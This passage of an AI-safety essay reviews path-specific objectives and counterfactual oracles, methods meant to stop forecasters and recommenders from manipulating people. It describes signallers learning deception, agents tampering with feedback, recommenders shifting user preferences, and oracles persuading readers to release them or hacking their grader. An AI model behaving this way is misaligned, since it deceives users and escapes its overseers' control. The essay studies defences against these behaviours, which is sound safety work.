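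With these payoffs, barging and then walking the long way would also score 1 under the path-specific objective, because the payoffs don't penalise an extra step. The objective therefore removes the incentive to barge but doesn't discourage it. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that a designer could penalise barging directly in this example. They intend the method for states such as political beliefs, where nobody can write down the right penalty.

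### The simulated recommender

Their second experiment uses a content-recommendation simulation that Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) introduced in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*. The simulation has 10 types of user and 10 types of article. At each step it samples users, choosing loyal types more often, and a small neural network picks an article for each. Users who click become more loyal. All users become more interested in the type of article they were shown, whether or not they clicked. Loyalty is the open path, and users' preferences are the delicate state.

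The networks learn by gradient descent to predict clicks. Every ten steps, a selection procedure called population-based training replaces the worst networks with copies of the best. This procedure can favour a network whose earlier recommendations made its users easier to predict. Farquhar and colleagues therefore apply the path-specific score at the selection step, and the gradient updates stay as they were. They tested all three baselines:

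- the policy baseline imposed the preferences that users would have developed under uniformly random recommendations;
- the state baseline assumed that each user's favourite type of article became slightly more of a favourite at every step;
- the fixed state kept preferences at their starting values.

Over 2,000 steps and 100 random seeds, the policy baseline and the two heuristics all slowed the drift in preferences compared with ordinary selection, while accuracy stayed similar. The policy baseline did marginally better than the heuristics. As intended, loyalty changed about as fast as before, because the objective still rewards it. Every variant added less than 15% to the training time. The experiment also included context swapping, a rival method that rotates networks among separate groups of users.

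Preferences still drifted, however. Even a random recommender caused some drift, because the simulator makes users more interested in anything they see. An accurate recommender causes more because it repeatedly shows users the same favourite topics. The simulated users lack the stability that, according to Farquhar and colleagues, safety requires. The experiment is better evidence about incentives than about users, because its designers built the drift into the simulator. They also could not say which preferences would have been good for the users to end up with, so the experiment has no oracle return to compare with the one in the barging task.

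### When all the reward runs through the cut path

The barging agent could still earn some reward after the cut because the long way didn't depend on the person's position. In *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023) built two games, one where some reward remains after the cut and one where none does. In both single-step games, a signaller knows something that a target doesn't, and the target acts after seeing the signaller's move. During training, the path-specific version removes the arrow from the signaller's move to the target's decision.

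In the first game, the signaller is strong with probability 0.9 and weak otherwise, and either defends or retreats. It gains 2 if the target doesn't attack, and 1 for defending when strong or retreating when weak. The target wants to attack only weak signallers. Without any safeguard, the signaller learns to defend every time. The target attacks only those who retreat, so a weak signaller gets 2 for defending and 1 for retreating honestly. Once the arrow is removed, the signaller can no longer gain by influencing the attack, so it retreats when weak to earn the 1. Its average payoff falls only slightly, from 2.9 to 2.8.

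In the second game, the target bets on a number that only the signaller can see, which is 0, 1 or 2 with equal probability. The signaller earns a reward when the bet is right, but one time in ten it would earn more if the target bet on the next number up. Its reward depends entirely on what the target does, so with the arrow removed, every report gets the same score and the path-specific signaller learns nothing. The target then has no information and can only guess.

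Changing the default wouldn't help, because any imposed bet makes the reward equal for all reports. The game has no path along which an honest report could earn anything. A forecaster is better off, because its forecast is still compared directly with the outcome after the cut. The risk of learning nothing is greatest for systems whose whole purpose is to influence people, such as tutors or advisers.

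Sahbane and colleagues compared the method with shielding, which checks each new policy for deception and keeps a known safe policy if the check fails. Shielding learned the best honest policy in both games. But it needs a safe policy to start from, and their check goes through every possible situation, which works only because the games are tiny. They also held the target's policy fixed during training, and they note that the best policies are easy to work out without training. The games show what the objective rewards but provide little evidence of how well it trains a capable agent.

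### Accuracy and shared noise

If the simulator is exact, the average score approaches the path-specific loss as the number of draws grows. A simulator learned from data adds errors of its own. For the alarm at p = 0.2, the squared error is 0.64 on draws where the shortage happens and 0.04 on the rest, so its standard deviation is 0.24. The average over 10,000 draws would typically be off by about 0.0024.

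Training mostly needs comparisons between candidates, and here shared noise helps. The variance of the difference between two losses L₁ and L₂ is

Var(L₁) + Var(L₂) − 2 Cov(L₁, L₂).

Reusing the same random numbers makes the losses rise and fall together, which increases the last term. Forecasts of 0 and 0.2 have path-specific losses of 0.20 and 0.16. The service needs 64 draws for this difference to be twice its standard error if it scores both forecasts on the same draws, and 544 per forecast if it uses separate draws.

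*Noise-free comparison of stochastic agent-based simulations using common random numbers* (Klein, Abeysuriya and colleagues, 2024) measures how many fewer runs are needed to compare disease simulations with and without a treatment when random numbers are matched person by person and decision by decision. For a package that prevents deaths from bleeding after childbirth, matching cut the number of runs needed for a given precision 38-fold when the package reached 10% of women, but only 3-fold when it reached 90%. In a simulated HIV programme, the reduction for estimating infections averted fell from 24-fold at five years to 2.3-fold at twenty and 1.4-fold at fifty. Shared random numbers help most when the two runs remain similar. In path-specific training, they would therefore help most when comparing slightly different versions of a model in short episodes.

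### Why the same seed is not enough

Most simulators take their random numbers from one long sequence, which is determined by a starting value called a seed. Using the same seed for both passes often doesn't give them the same noise, as Buffalo, Pearson and Klein (2026) explain in *Realizing Common Random Numbers*. Suppose a simulated person catches an infection in the first run, and the program draws a number for the incubation time. In the second run, a vaccine prevents the infection, so the program skips that draw. Everyone after that person in the second run then gets a number that the first run used for something else.

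In the alarm example, mismatched random numbers would only make comparisons noisier, but in the two-step recommender they change the quantity being estimated. If an extra draw in one pass misaligns the two, whether a user returns after the new mix becomes unrelated to whether the same user would have returned after the usual one. This is the independent case from earlier, so the new mix scores 0.42 instead of 0.50, and taking more samples would not correct the error. Buffalo and colleagues warn that any analysis that splits an effect into paths has the same problem, because it has to change one variable while holding all the noise fixed.

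Their remedy is to compute each random number from the seed and a label for the event, such as "user 17, second visit", so that skipping one event doesn't change the random numbers for the others. This need not be slow. Of two suitable generators, one takes about twice as long as a common standard generator and the other is about 5% faster than the standard one, not counting the time to build the labels. A designer can check for misaligned noise by adding a step that draws random numbers but changes nothing else. If the results change, the noise was not aligned, but unchanged results don't prove that it was.

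Choosing the labels takes judgement. Buffalo and colleagues give the example of a patient who has the same appointment in both runs but sees a different health worker. The random draw that determines whether the patient is infected could be labelled by appointment, in which case it carries over, or by the pair of patient and health worker, in which case a new draw is made. Similarly, the random draw behind a click in a recommender could be labelled by visit or by the combination of user and clip.

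Even when the random numbers match, the score can depend on how the program turns them into outcomes. In the example above, a user returned after the new mix if their number was below 0.6. If users instead returned when their number was above 0.4, the return rate would still be 60%, but nobody who returns after the usual mix would return after the new one, and the new mix would score 0.30. *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models* (2019) demonstrates the problem for outcomes with several categories. A program can pick a category by dividing the range from 0 to 1 into intervals and checking which one a random number falls in. Rearranging the intervals leaves every probability the same but can change what would have happened to a given case under another action.

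So "exact" has to mean more than correct probabilities. In a simulator of real people, choosing one line of code over another means making an assumption about individuals, and the designer may not notice.

### The cost of extra runs

If a forecaster affects the outcome only through its readers, the method needs very little computation, because the default outcome is the same for every candidate and one simulator run is enough to score them all. If some paths stay open, each candidate needs its own second run, so comparing ten candidates takes eleven runs per draw (one default run plus one per candidate) instead of ten.

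Long episodes can require much more computation. If every decision needs its own default run to the end of the episode, an episode of 100 steps requires about 5,000 extra simulated steps, and one of 1,000 steps requires about half a million. The recommender experiment kept its overhead under 15% partly because it used the path-specific score only once every ten steps, at selection. A fixed state avoids the default run, which may be the best practical argument for it despite the risk of lock-in.

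### Larger tests

No later study appears to have repeated the recommender experiment or tried the two-pass simulation in a much larger environment. The closest large test came earlier, in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020), which trained neural-network agents in a 3D world where they could tamper with their training feedback. Farquhar and colleagues class decoupled approval as a policy baseline whose default policy is the agent's own, sampled a second time.

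At each step, the agent draws two actions independently from its policy. It performs one and asks a supervisor to rate the other, and training reinforces only the rated action. If the performed action tampers with the feedback, it inflates the rating of whichever action the agent asked about. Training therefore doesn't favor tampering, and the average update is the same as it would be with uncorrupted feedback. In the experiments, standard algorithms learned to tamper, while agents trained this way avoided it and still did well at the task.

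This is encouraging evidence that removing an incentive from the training signal can work with deep networks. *MONA* (2025) is too, as it removes an agent's incentive to influence later states by optimising each step on its own. But decoupled approval needs no default run or recorded state, so its success doesn't test the hardest parts of the simulation method. Its guarantee also assumes that tampering shifts all ratings by the same amount, and Uesato and colleagues say that many realistic forms of tampering would not.

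## What changes when the simulator is learned from data?

Real services rarely have an exact simulator of their users, so a designer must build one from records of their behavior. The two-pass procedure stays the same, with a fitted model in place of known rules. For the alarm service, the model has two parts. One predicts whether readers panic, given the morning's features and the published forecast. The other predicts whether a shortage follows, given the features and whether readers panicked. The designer fits both parts to logged mornings, sets the forecast to "none published" and counts how often a shortage occurs in the simulation. Kehrenberg and colleagues note that a detailed enough simulation lets a designer train without any real deployments, but that fitting one introduces estimation error.

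That error carries over to the forecast. Suppose the model has learned that shortages happen on 25% of mornings without panic, when the true rate is 20%. The average simulated loss is then (p − 0.25)² + 0.1875, which is lowest at p = 0.25, exactly 0.05 above the true rate. Simulating more mornings brings the trained forecast closer to 0.25 but doesn't correct this error. The forecast would typically land about 0.004 away from 0.25 with 10,000 simulated mornings, and about 0.0004 away with a million.

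The mistake reduces accuracy slightly here, raising the real path-specific loss from 0.16 to 0.1625. It still gives the service no incentive to steer its readers.

### Too few cases near the default

A short log can easily produce an error of 0.05. If the log contains n calm mornings, the learned panic-free rate has a standard error of 0.4/√n, which is 0.05 for 64 calm mornings and 0.01 for 1,600. A service that usually publishes forecasts near 0.9 sets off a panic nine days in ten, so it would need almost two years to record 64 calm mornings.

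When data near the default are scarce, the result depends heavily on the shape the designer assumes for people's response. Lin and Zrnic (2023), in *Plug-in Performative Optimization*, study how much a wrong assumption worsens the result. Their method deploys randomly chosen predictors, fits a response model from a family chosen in advance to the resulting data, and computes which predictor would do best if that model were true. Their goal is to find the performative optimum, but a designer can also get a path-specific loss by evaluating the fitted response at the default output.

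They prove that the chosen predictor's loss exceeds the best possible loss by at most

2 × (misspecification error + statistical error).

The statistical error comes from limited data and shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the sample size. The misspecification error is the largest gap between the real loss and the loss under the model that would be fitted with unlimited data. More data doesn't shrink this error, because the model family may not contain any model that matches the real response.

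The alarm shows how this can happen. Suppose low forecasts frighten readers more than the toy example assumed, so that they panic with probability 1.6p − 0.6p² instead of p. The shortage rate after publishing p is then 0.2 + 0.8p − 0.3p². If the service tries forecasts spread evenly between 0 and 1 and fits a straight line, it will get 0.25 + 0.5p even with unlimited data. It therefore estimates the no-forecast rate as 0.25 instead of 0.2, despite having tried plenty of forecasts close to zero. This is because the line that fits best over the whole range misses the curve at both ends. Lin and Zrnic's argument, applied to the path-specific loss, would allow an excess of up to 0.1 here. The actual excess is 0.0025, so the bound can be very loose.

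Lin and Zrnic fitted a linear model to simulated responses that sometimes had a quadratic term. The excess loss fell equally quickly with or without that term, but it levelled off above zero when the term was present and approached zero when it was absent. A method that assumed no model improved much more slowly, so a somewhat wrong model can still be the better choice when data are limited. They also mention a "step 0", in which the designer first deploys a default model and collects data from it. For a forecaster's path-specific loss, that step would supply the most useful data.

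### Hidden common causes

A longer log doesn't help if something unrecorded affects both the reaction and the outcome. Suppose rumours of a refinery fire circulate on half of all mornings and nobody records them. Without panic, the probability of a shortage is 0.3 on mornings with rumours and 0.1 on the others, which averages to the usual 0.2. The service publishes 0.4, and readers panic on 60% of the mornings with rumours but only 20% of the others.

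Only a third of the calm mornings then have rumours, so the shortage rate on calm mornings is 0.17. A model fitted to this log would learn 0.17 as the panic-free rate. But if nobody panics when the service publishes nothing, the correct rate is still 0.2. The rate in the log is lower because rumours were less common on calm mornings, not because calm prevented shortages.

### Errors that build up, and systems that find them

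Simulating a long episode means feeding the model its own predictions, so small errors accumulate. Suppose real users have a 4% chance of leaving a site for good after each session, but the model has learned 2%. After one session, the simulation is off by two percentage points. After 50 sessions, 36% of the simulated users remain, compared with 13% of the real ones. The default run accumulates errors in the same way, so the second pass may impose the tastes of users who in reality would have left long before.

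Training can also select for the simulator's mistakes. Suppose a recommender chooses among 20 mixes of clips that all have a true score of 0.5, and the simulator's score for each is off by a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.05. The highest simulated score will be about 0.59 on average, and the recommender will choose that mix because the simulator overrates it. A system that searches through millions of policies can find many more of these mistakes. The alarm forecaster can't exploit them this way, because its simulated default outcome is the same whatever it publishes. The risk arises when the objective leaves some paths open and the system's actions can take the simulation into situations that the log barely covers.

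### Estimating preferences under a safe policy

In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) learned a user model from the lists of items shown to users and the items they chose, which is the kind of data a real recommender records.

1. A neural network reads a user's history and outputs a probability distribution over the user's next preferences.
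2. An assumed choice rule converts those preferences into a probability of choosing each item on the next list. Training adjusts the network until the recorded choices become likely.
3. To predict the effect of a new recommender, the program draws a list from it, draws a simulated choice, adds both to the history and repeats.

This procedure predicts what current users would do next, but the old recommender may already have changed their tastes. A path-specific objective requires knowing what those tastes would have been under the default from the beginning. Carroll and colleagues therefore train another network to infer a user's initial preferences from later behaviour. A further network starts from that estimate and predicts how the preferences would have developed under a safe policy, which in their experiments recommends at random. Because random recommendations offer everyone the same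 mix at every step, the researchers skipped simulating users' choices and trained a network to output the resulting preferences directly.

The method needs the choice rule because the log contains only choices, and different preferences can lead to the same choices. It also assumes that the actual and counterfactual versions of a user start with the same preferences, but that everything random afterwards is independent between the two. This is the independence assumption from the two-step recommender, applied among users with the same initial preferences.

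Carroll and colleagues then use the estimate differently from a path-specific objective. They add up three measures of engagement, which value the chosen items by the user's current preferences, by the initial preferences and by the preferences that random recommendations would have produced. Their recommender is still rewarded for satisfying tastes that it has changed, but it is penalized as the user's current preferences move away from the other two sets. A path-specific objective would neither reward nor penalize the change. It could still use their estimate of preferences under the safe policy, because a policy baseline needs that estimate.

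The researchers tested the method on simulated users, whose true preferences they could look up. They trained the model on 10,000 ten-step histories collected under a mixture of recommenders. The model predicted fairly well how the preferences of 1,000 users would spread out under random recommendations, a policy that had not produced any of the training data. The researchers then trained two recommenders inside the learned model and scored each one with both the learned model and the true user dynamics.

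| Preferences used to value the chosen items | No penalty, learned model | No penalty, true dynamics | With penalty, learned model | With penalty, true dynamics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current | 6.49 | 6.40 | 5.78 | 5.48 |
| Initial | −0.80 | −1.24 | 4.94 | 5.61 |
| Under random recommendations | 1.48 | −1.83 | 4.41 | 4.43 |
| Total | 7.17 | 3.36 | 15.15 | 15.52 |

The learned model ranked the two recommenders correctly, but its estimate of the unpenalised one's total was more than twice the true value. Most of that gap is in the third row, which depends on the counterfactual preferences. For the penalised recommender, the same row is almost exact. One plausible reason is that the unpenalised recommender moves users' preferences far from what they would otherwise have been, so their behaviour contains less information about their initial preferences. If so, the estimate is least reliable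 for recommenders that shift preferences the most, which are also the ones that most need checking.

The table shows little sign of a recommender exploiting the model. The penalised recommender trained on the learned total, and its true total was slightly higher than the learned one. But it could choose among only six kinds of list, so it had few chances to find errors in the model. The method also knew in advance the rule by which simulated users made choices, although its predictions remained accurate when the researchers gave it a somewhat wrong rule.

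### Language models as simulated users

A designer can also prompt a large language model to play the reader, which lets the designer ask about situations that the log doesn't contain, such as a morning with no forecast. In *Large language models can predict the results of social science experiments*, Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4 simulate representative samples of Americans in 70 survey experiments, which together measured 469 effects. The simulated effects correlated strongly with the real ones, even for studies that came out after the model's training data ended, but the simulated effects were systematically too large.

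A high correlation means the simulator tends to rank effects correctly, but a path-specific loss depends on their size. Suppose the alarm service always publishes 0.4, which raises the shortage rate from 0.2 to 0.4. A simulator that gets the direction right but overestimates the effect by 50% would subtract 0.3 instead of 0.2, and so estimate the no-forecast rate at 0.1.

A good fit to ordinary behaviour also doesn't guarantee a good estimate of effects. Li and Ji (2026), in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, simulated 59,508 participants from 62 countries in an experiment on 11 ways of influencing climate attitudes and behaviour. Three language models predicted individual answers about as well as simple regressions did, but their estimates of the treatment effects were off by 8.7 to 9.4 percentage points, compared with 4.3 to 4.4 for the regressions.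 The language models were small and are now dated, so current ones may do better.

Another of Li and Ji's results matters more for designers who have only logs. They looked for the best prompt using only the control group, much as a designer with data from a single policy would have to. The prompt that best matched people's answers made the effect estimates worse in 8 of 9 combinations of model and outcome, while a prompt with a less consistent fit improved them in 8 of 9. The largest errors were in behaviour, which the simulated answers linked too closely to attitudes. With GPT-4o-mini, the correlation between belief and action was 0.39 in the simulated answers and 0.11 in the human ones. The reaction that matters for the alarm service, whether people rush to buy fuel, is also a behaviour.

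Hidden common causes can also enter through the prompt. *The Illusion of Intervention* (Lin, Yun and colleagues, 2026) shows that a language model fills in whatever a description of a person leaves out, and that the treatment influences what it fills in. If the prompt says that a reader has just seen a forecast of 0.9, the model may simulate someone who lives somewhere prone to shortages. The simulated readers with and without the forecast then live in different kinds of places, so comparing them mixes the effect of the forecast with the effect of where they live.

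To detect this, Lin and colleagues ask the simulated person about traits that the treatment can't change, such as race or citizenship, and check whether the answers differ between conditions. They found substantial differences in several families of models. Fixing more details in the description often helped, but adding general demographics such as income and education sometimes made the differences larger. Adding answers to questions closely related to the experiment usually reduced them.

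Simulated users may also be easier to persuade than real ones, and training would exploit such a mistake. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (Chen, 2026) compared simulated replies with 2,790 real conversations between an AI sales agent and customers of a Chinese matchmaking service. At chosen points, the simulator received the real conversation and wrote the customer's next message. It reproduced eventual buyers' replies well, but it made people who never bought seem too interested. After a sales pitch, 75% of the simulated customers weighed up the offer, compared with 45% of the real ones. Telling the simulator that it could lose interest reduced the average error, mostly by making eventual buyers too reluctant.

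An agent trained on these simulated customers would have an incentive to pitch more often than real customers would reward, though Chen did not train one. The test also excludes the errors that build up when a simulator runs on its own, because every prediction started from a real conversation.

More training on human data narrows some of these gaps. In *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, Kolluri, Wu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on 2.9 million responses from 210 experiments. Their best model's predictions aligned 36% better with people's responses in studies outside its training data. But this measures how realistic the responses are, and Li and Ji's results are a reason to test the effects separately.

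### Correcting the simulator with a small random sample

A simulator doesn't have to be right if the designer can measure how wrong it is. Withholding the forecast on a few randomly chosen mornings reveals what really happens under the default. If g is the simulator's probability of a shortage without a forecast and Y is the real outcome, then

corrected rate = average of g over all mornings + average of (Y − g) over withheld mornings.

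The second term estimates the simulator's average error. In the running example it would be about −0.05, which corrects 0.25 to 0.20. Statisticians call this prediction-powered inference. The withheld mornings are a random sample, so the corrected rate is unbiased however bad the simulator is, provided the designer did not fit the simulator to those mornings. The same formula works for training if the designer replaces g and Y with the simulated and real losses of a candidate forecast.

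If the simulator gives 0.25 every morning, the service needs 256 withheld mornings to detect an error of 0.05 at two standard errors. A simulator that gives the same number every day also adds nothing to the corrected estimate, which is just the average outcome on the withheld mornings.

A simulator saves data when its predictions reflect differences in risk between mornings. Suppose that, without panic, the risk of a shortage is 0 on half of all mornings and 0.4 on the other half, and the simulator predicts 0.05 and 0.45. Its predictions are still 0.05 too high, but they explain some of the variation between mornings. The variance of Y − g is 0.12, compared with 0.16 for Y alone, so 75 withheld mornings give the same precision as 100 would without the simulator.

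Researchers have tested such corrections mainly in randomised trials. In one setting, *Leveraging Large Language Models to Improve Precision in Randomized Controlled Trials* (2026) found a gain in precision equivalent to almost 50% more participants. But *AI-Assisted Variance Reduction in Randomized Experiments* (2026) found that, on a technology platform, language-model predictions added little to data on users' earlier behaviour. The benefit therefore depends on whether the simulator provides information that simpler data lack. *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data* (van Loon and Kanopka, 2026) works out when several such estimators improve precision and how to divide a budget between human data and predictions.

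Correcting the simulator's average error can still leave errors on particular occasions. If the simulator is 0.05 too high on half of all mornings and 0.05 too low on the rest, its average error is zero, but a forecaster trained on it would be wrong every morning. The designer has to compare outcomes within groups of similar mornings, and each group needs its own withheld episodes. A recommender with open paths also needs fresh samples, because its policy changes during training and leads users into situations that earlier samples didn't cover.

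## Can forecasts be withheld at random to supply training data?

The withheld mornings that reveal a simulator's error can also train a forecaster directly, without any simulator. Armstrong and O'Rourke call this design a counterfactual oracle, and they call a withheld episode an erasure. Each episode has four steps:

1. The system answers a question, and a computer stores the answer where nobody can read it.
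2. A random draw selects the episode for withholding with a small fixed probability, say 5%.
3. If the draw selects the episode, nobody ever reads the answer. An automatic system waits for the outcome, scores the answer and passes the score to the training algorithm.
4. If the draw doesn't select it, the system receives a reward of zero and shuts down. Only then do people read the answer.

The reward is therefore

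R = I_E · S(F, o),

where o is the answer, F is the quantity in question, S is a proper scoring rule, and I_E is 1 in withheld episodes and 0 in all others. If the withholding probability is ε, the expected reward for answering o is

ε · E[S(F, o) | E] + (1 − ε) · 0.

The factor ε is the same for every answer, so the best answer is the one with the highest average score on withheld episodes. Nobody reads the answer in those episodes, so it can't change F. Under a proper scoring rule for a numerical quantity, such as negative squared error, the best answer is then E[F | E]. Because the draw is random, E[F | E] is the average outcome when the service publishes nothing, which is 0.2 for the alarm.

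Armstrong and O'Rourke assume that at least one possible answer would persuade its readers to release the oracle, and that release would earn the oracle the maximum reward. Their design gives the oracle no extra reward for this answer, because the oracle has already shut down with a reward of zero by the time anyone reads it. If nobody reads the answer, the reward depends only on its accuracy.

The zeros don't affect which answer is best, but a reinforcement learner that treats them as feedback would get an uninformative signal 95% of the time. A designer can avoid this by skipping the training update on published episodes.

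Under this design, people can ask only questions whose answers the automatic system can check in a withheld episode. Asking whether a medical treatment will work is useful only if somebody still tries the treatment when the answer is withheld. But the system can score many questions in one withheld episode by adding up their scores.

*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* describes a variant in which erasures happen only inside the model the system uses for planning. People can then read every answer, but the result depends on how accurate that model is.

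### The 26 companies

Armstrong and O'Rourke tested their design on a small neural network with one hidden layer of 128 units that predicted the profits of 26 fictional companies. If nobody sees the forecast, company number i earns 26 − i, so profits range from 25 down to 0. If people see it, the company earns 70% of that amount plus 60% of the forecast. The network learned only from episodes in which the forecast was withheld, and its error on those episodes fell to zero.

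The error doesn't go to zero on published episodes, and the rules of the experiment determine how much remains. If a company would earn x without a forecast, the trained network predicts x, and the company then earns 0.7x + 0.6x = 1.3x, so the forecast is too low by 0.3x. The average of x² across the 26 companies is 212.5, so the mean squared error is 0.09 × 212.5, or about 19.

To be accurate after publication, the network would have to forecast the fixed point, 1.75x, which is 10.5 for a company that would earn 6 without a forecast. The experiment confirms that training on episodes with withheld forecasts teaches the network to predict what happens without a forecast, but it is an easy test. The profits contain no randomness, so it doesn't show how much data the method needs, and such a simple network was unlikely to find a way around the design.

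*Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* objects that the no-forecast answer assumes nobody will read it, which anyone reading it knows is false. It proposes reporting a set of values instead. For simple questions about probabilities, and under a mild assumption about how readers respond, the set is an interval from the no-forecast answer to the fixed point that repeated forecasting would reach. The alarm service would report "0.2 to 0.4". Withheld episodes could supply the 0.2, but finding the 0.4 requires data on how readers respond to published forecasts.

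### A version for machine learning, and the objections to it

Wei Dai translated the design into standard machine-learning terms in *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* (2019). Training is supervised, meaning the algorithm compares each answer with a correct label from a process that the answer can't influence. Learning continues after deployment, so the system can adapt when the world changes. A random draw picks the training episodes.

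The last part of the method, making the random draw after the system has answered, comes from Paul Christiano's *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data*. If the system can't predict the draw, it can't behave differently on training cases, so good behaviour on those is evidence of good behaviour on the rest. Christiano thinks this is more than most applications need, and would be surprised if researchers ever had to use a cryptographic random number generator. The guarantee applies to how the system answers, not to how accurate its answers are after publication, as the 26 companies show.

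Alex Turner objected that the system could still causally affect the physical machine that computes the loss. Making the grader hard to hack would then be like making a prison hard to escape from, because a capable system would still look for a way out. Wei Dai replied that the risk seems much smaller if a computer merely stores the answer and later measures its distance from an independently produced label. Christiano answered that gradient descent would not train the system to hack the grader. The danger would come from an inner alignment failure, in which the trained system has acquired a goal different from its training objective.

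Wei Dai then pointed out that such a failure would be hard to rule out. One system might try to minimise its error by any available means, including changing the label, while another ignores any influence it has on the label. If neither gets a chance to interfere during training, both behave identically and earn the same scores. The designer wants the second, which Wei Dai called "a rather unnatural kind of agent". This seems to me a real limit on the method, because withholding forecasts controls what training rewards but can't by itself determine the trained system's goal.

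The discussion also covered systems that give up accuracy in one episode to do better in later ones. Whether training favours them depends on how the designer selects and retrains models, which is a separate problem from withholding forecasts. Wei Dai adds that an oracle may perform badly while it adapts to a change in the world, and that it might predict that a hostile party will later control its training signal and start answering to suit that party.

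### Leaks, other forecasters and spillover

A withheld episode gives the right answer only if no forecast affects its outcome. Suppose that one withheld alarm forecast in ten leaks to all readers. The average loss on withheld mornings is then

0.9 × [(p − 0.2)² + 0.16] + 0.1 × [0.2 + 0.1p],

which is lowest at p = 0.194. If the service instead keeps refitting its forecast to the rate on withheld mornings, it settles at 0.211. Both errors are small because the alarm can do little to improve its score by influencing readers. In Armstrong and O'Rourke's worst case, where one answer would earn the maximum reward if anybody read it, even a small chance of a leak could make that answer worth giving.

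They also warn against asking a second oracle the same question after withholding the first one's answer. If people read the second answer, the first oracle learns what happens when only its own forecast is withheld, E[F | E₁], instead of when both are, E[F | E₁, E₂].

A commenter on Wei Dai's post pointed out that this can happen without anyone breaking the rule if several organisations run their own oracles. Suppose two alarm services each independently withhold a random 5% of their forecasts, and readers respond to the average of the forecasts they see. On 95% of the first service's withheld mornings, readers still see the second service's forecast. If both services refit to their own withheld mornings, their forecasts settle where p = 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.95p, which is about 0.38 and close to the fixed point of 0.4. If they share one random draw and withhold on the same mornings, both learn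 0.2.

*Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) reaches a similar conclusion about conditioning a model on a world in which nobody reads its predictions. Ideally, that world would contain no other predictors, or people would ignore them all. But people rarely ignore powerful predictors, so a model conditioned on their doing so may infer that something strange is going on. A real random draw provides an ordinary reason for a forecast to be missing, but only if its forecaster takes part in the draw.

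A forecast given in one case can also affect the outcomes of others, since a driver who gets no traffic forecast still shares the road with drivers who got one. The usual remedy is to withhold forecasts from a whole town at once. This takes more data, because outcomes in the same town tend to be alike. With 100 cases per town and a correlation of 0.02 between their outcomes, the designer needs about three times as many cases (1 + 99 × 0.02 = 2.98).

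### How many forecasts to withhold

When none of these problems arises, withheld episodes give an unbiased estimate, but the sample is small. Estimating the alarm's no-forecast rate with a standard error of 0.01 takes 1,600 withheld mornings, the same as the number of calm mornings needed in a log. If the service withheld 5% of forecasts, it would need 32,000 mornings, or about 88 years. Withholding half would shorten this to just under nine years.

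A service that can accept a standard error of 0.05 needs only 64 withheld mornings, which takes three and a half years at 5%. Covering more places also speeds up collection. A service with separate forecasts for 1,000 towns would issue 32,000 in about a month, although a refinery fire that hits many towns on the same day would reduce the number of independent cases. But if the risk differs between ten kinds of morning, each kind needs its own 1,600 withheld mornings.

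Rare events need far more data. For an event with probability q, a relative standard error of r takes

(1 − q)/(q r²)

withheld episodes. If the event happens once in 1,000 episodes and the designer wants its probability to within 10%, that is 99,900 withheld episodes, or about two million in all at a rate of 5%. Roughly 100 of the withheld episodes would contain the event, and this number hardly changes with how rare the event is. If a warning could have prevented the event, the designer has to let about 100 of them happen without one.

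Operators will be tempted never to withhold a forecast when the stakes are high. Suppose a refinery is down on one morning in ten, and without a forecast the shortage rate is 0.65 on those mornings and 0.15 on the others, for an average of 0.2. If the service always publishes when the refinery is down, the mornings with no forecast will have a shortage rate of 0.15 instead of 0.2, and will provide no data on what happens when the refinery is down. If the service instead withheld forecasts on a smaller share of those mornings than of the others, it would still collect some data on them, which the designer could weight more heavily to correct for the difference.

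### Holdout sets for clinical risk scores

Medicine has the closest practical counterpart. A clinical risk score estimates a patient's chance of a bad outcome so that doctors can treat those at high risk. If the treatment works, the records show high-scoring patients doing well, and a new score fitted to those records underestimates the risk for similar patients. *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating* (Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues, 2022) proposes calculating no score for a random group of patients. Doctors treat this holdout set by ordinary good practice, and the next version of the score is trained only on these patients' outcomes.

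The default output here is "no score", and the new score estimates the risk under ordinary care. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues explain why a fixed point, a score that accounts for its own effect, would be a poor substitute. Suppose a patient's risk is 50% without treatment and 10% with it, and doctors treat more intensively when the score is higher. The fixed point might be 30%, which would lead to milder treatment than a patient with a 50% untreated risk needs.

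Patients who received a score but no treatment can't replace a holdout set, because doctors had reasons for leaving them untreated. *Measuring Model Performance in the Presence of an Intervention* (2025) makes the same point about checking a model's accuracy, and recommends using the control group of a randomised trial instead. It also gives a weighting method that uses data from the treated group as well, without introducing bias.

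The size of the holdout set involves a trade-off between the patients in it, who go without a score, and later patients, who get a more accurate score if the set is large. For N patients in total and n in the holdout set, Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues minimise

k₁n + k₂(n)(N − n),

where k₁ is the average cost per patient without a score, and k₂(n) is the average cost per patient with a score trained on n cases. If k₂(n) = c + a/n, so that the harm from an imperfect score shrinks in proportion to 1/n, the best size is

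n = √(aN/(k₁ − c)).

A population four times as large therefore needs a holdout set only twice as large. The holdout set should be smaller when going without a score does more harm, and larger when the score is hard to learn.

They also prove that with a suitable holdout size and updating schedule, the total harm beyond what would occur with a perfect score grows no faster than N^(2/3). If a health service never updates the score, or refits it to patients it has already affected, this excess harm grows at least in proportion to N. The proof assumes that risks drift over time and that harm is proportional to the score's squared error. The result applies to large populations, so it doesn't guarantee that a holdout set is worthwhile in a small one.

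Their main example is a score for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous blood-pressure disorder of pregnancy that doctors can help prevent with aspirin. They consider a population with 80,000 pregnancies a year and a score refitted every five years, which gives N = 400,000. Two estimation methods give optimal holdout sets of 10,271 and 13,313 women, or about 3% of the total. The expected number of cases is almost the same for both, 8,172 and 8,164, so the exact size matters little near the optimum. They advise erring toward a larger set, because expected cases rise faster when the set is too small than when it is too large.

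These numbers illustrate the method and shouldn't guide a real programme. The researchers had no access to the original patient data and used synthetic data to estimate how accuracy improves with sample size. They also handle aspirin's effect inconsistently. They say it leaves about 63% of the untreated risk, but their formula uses 37%.

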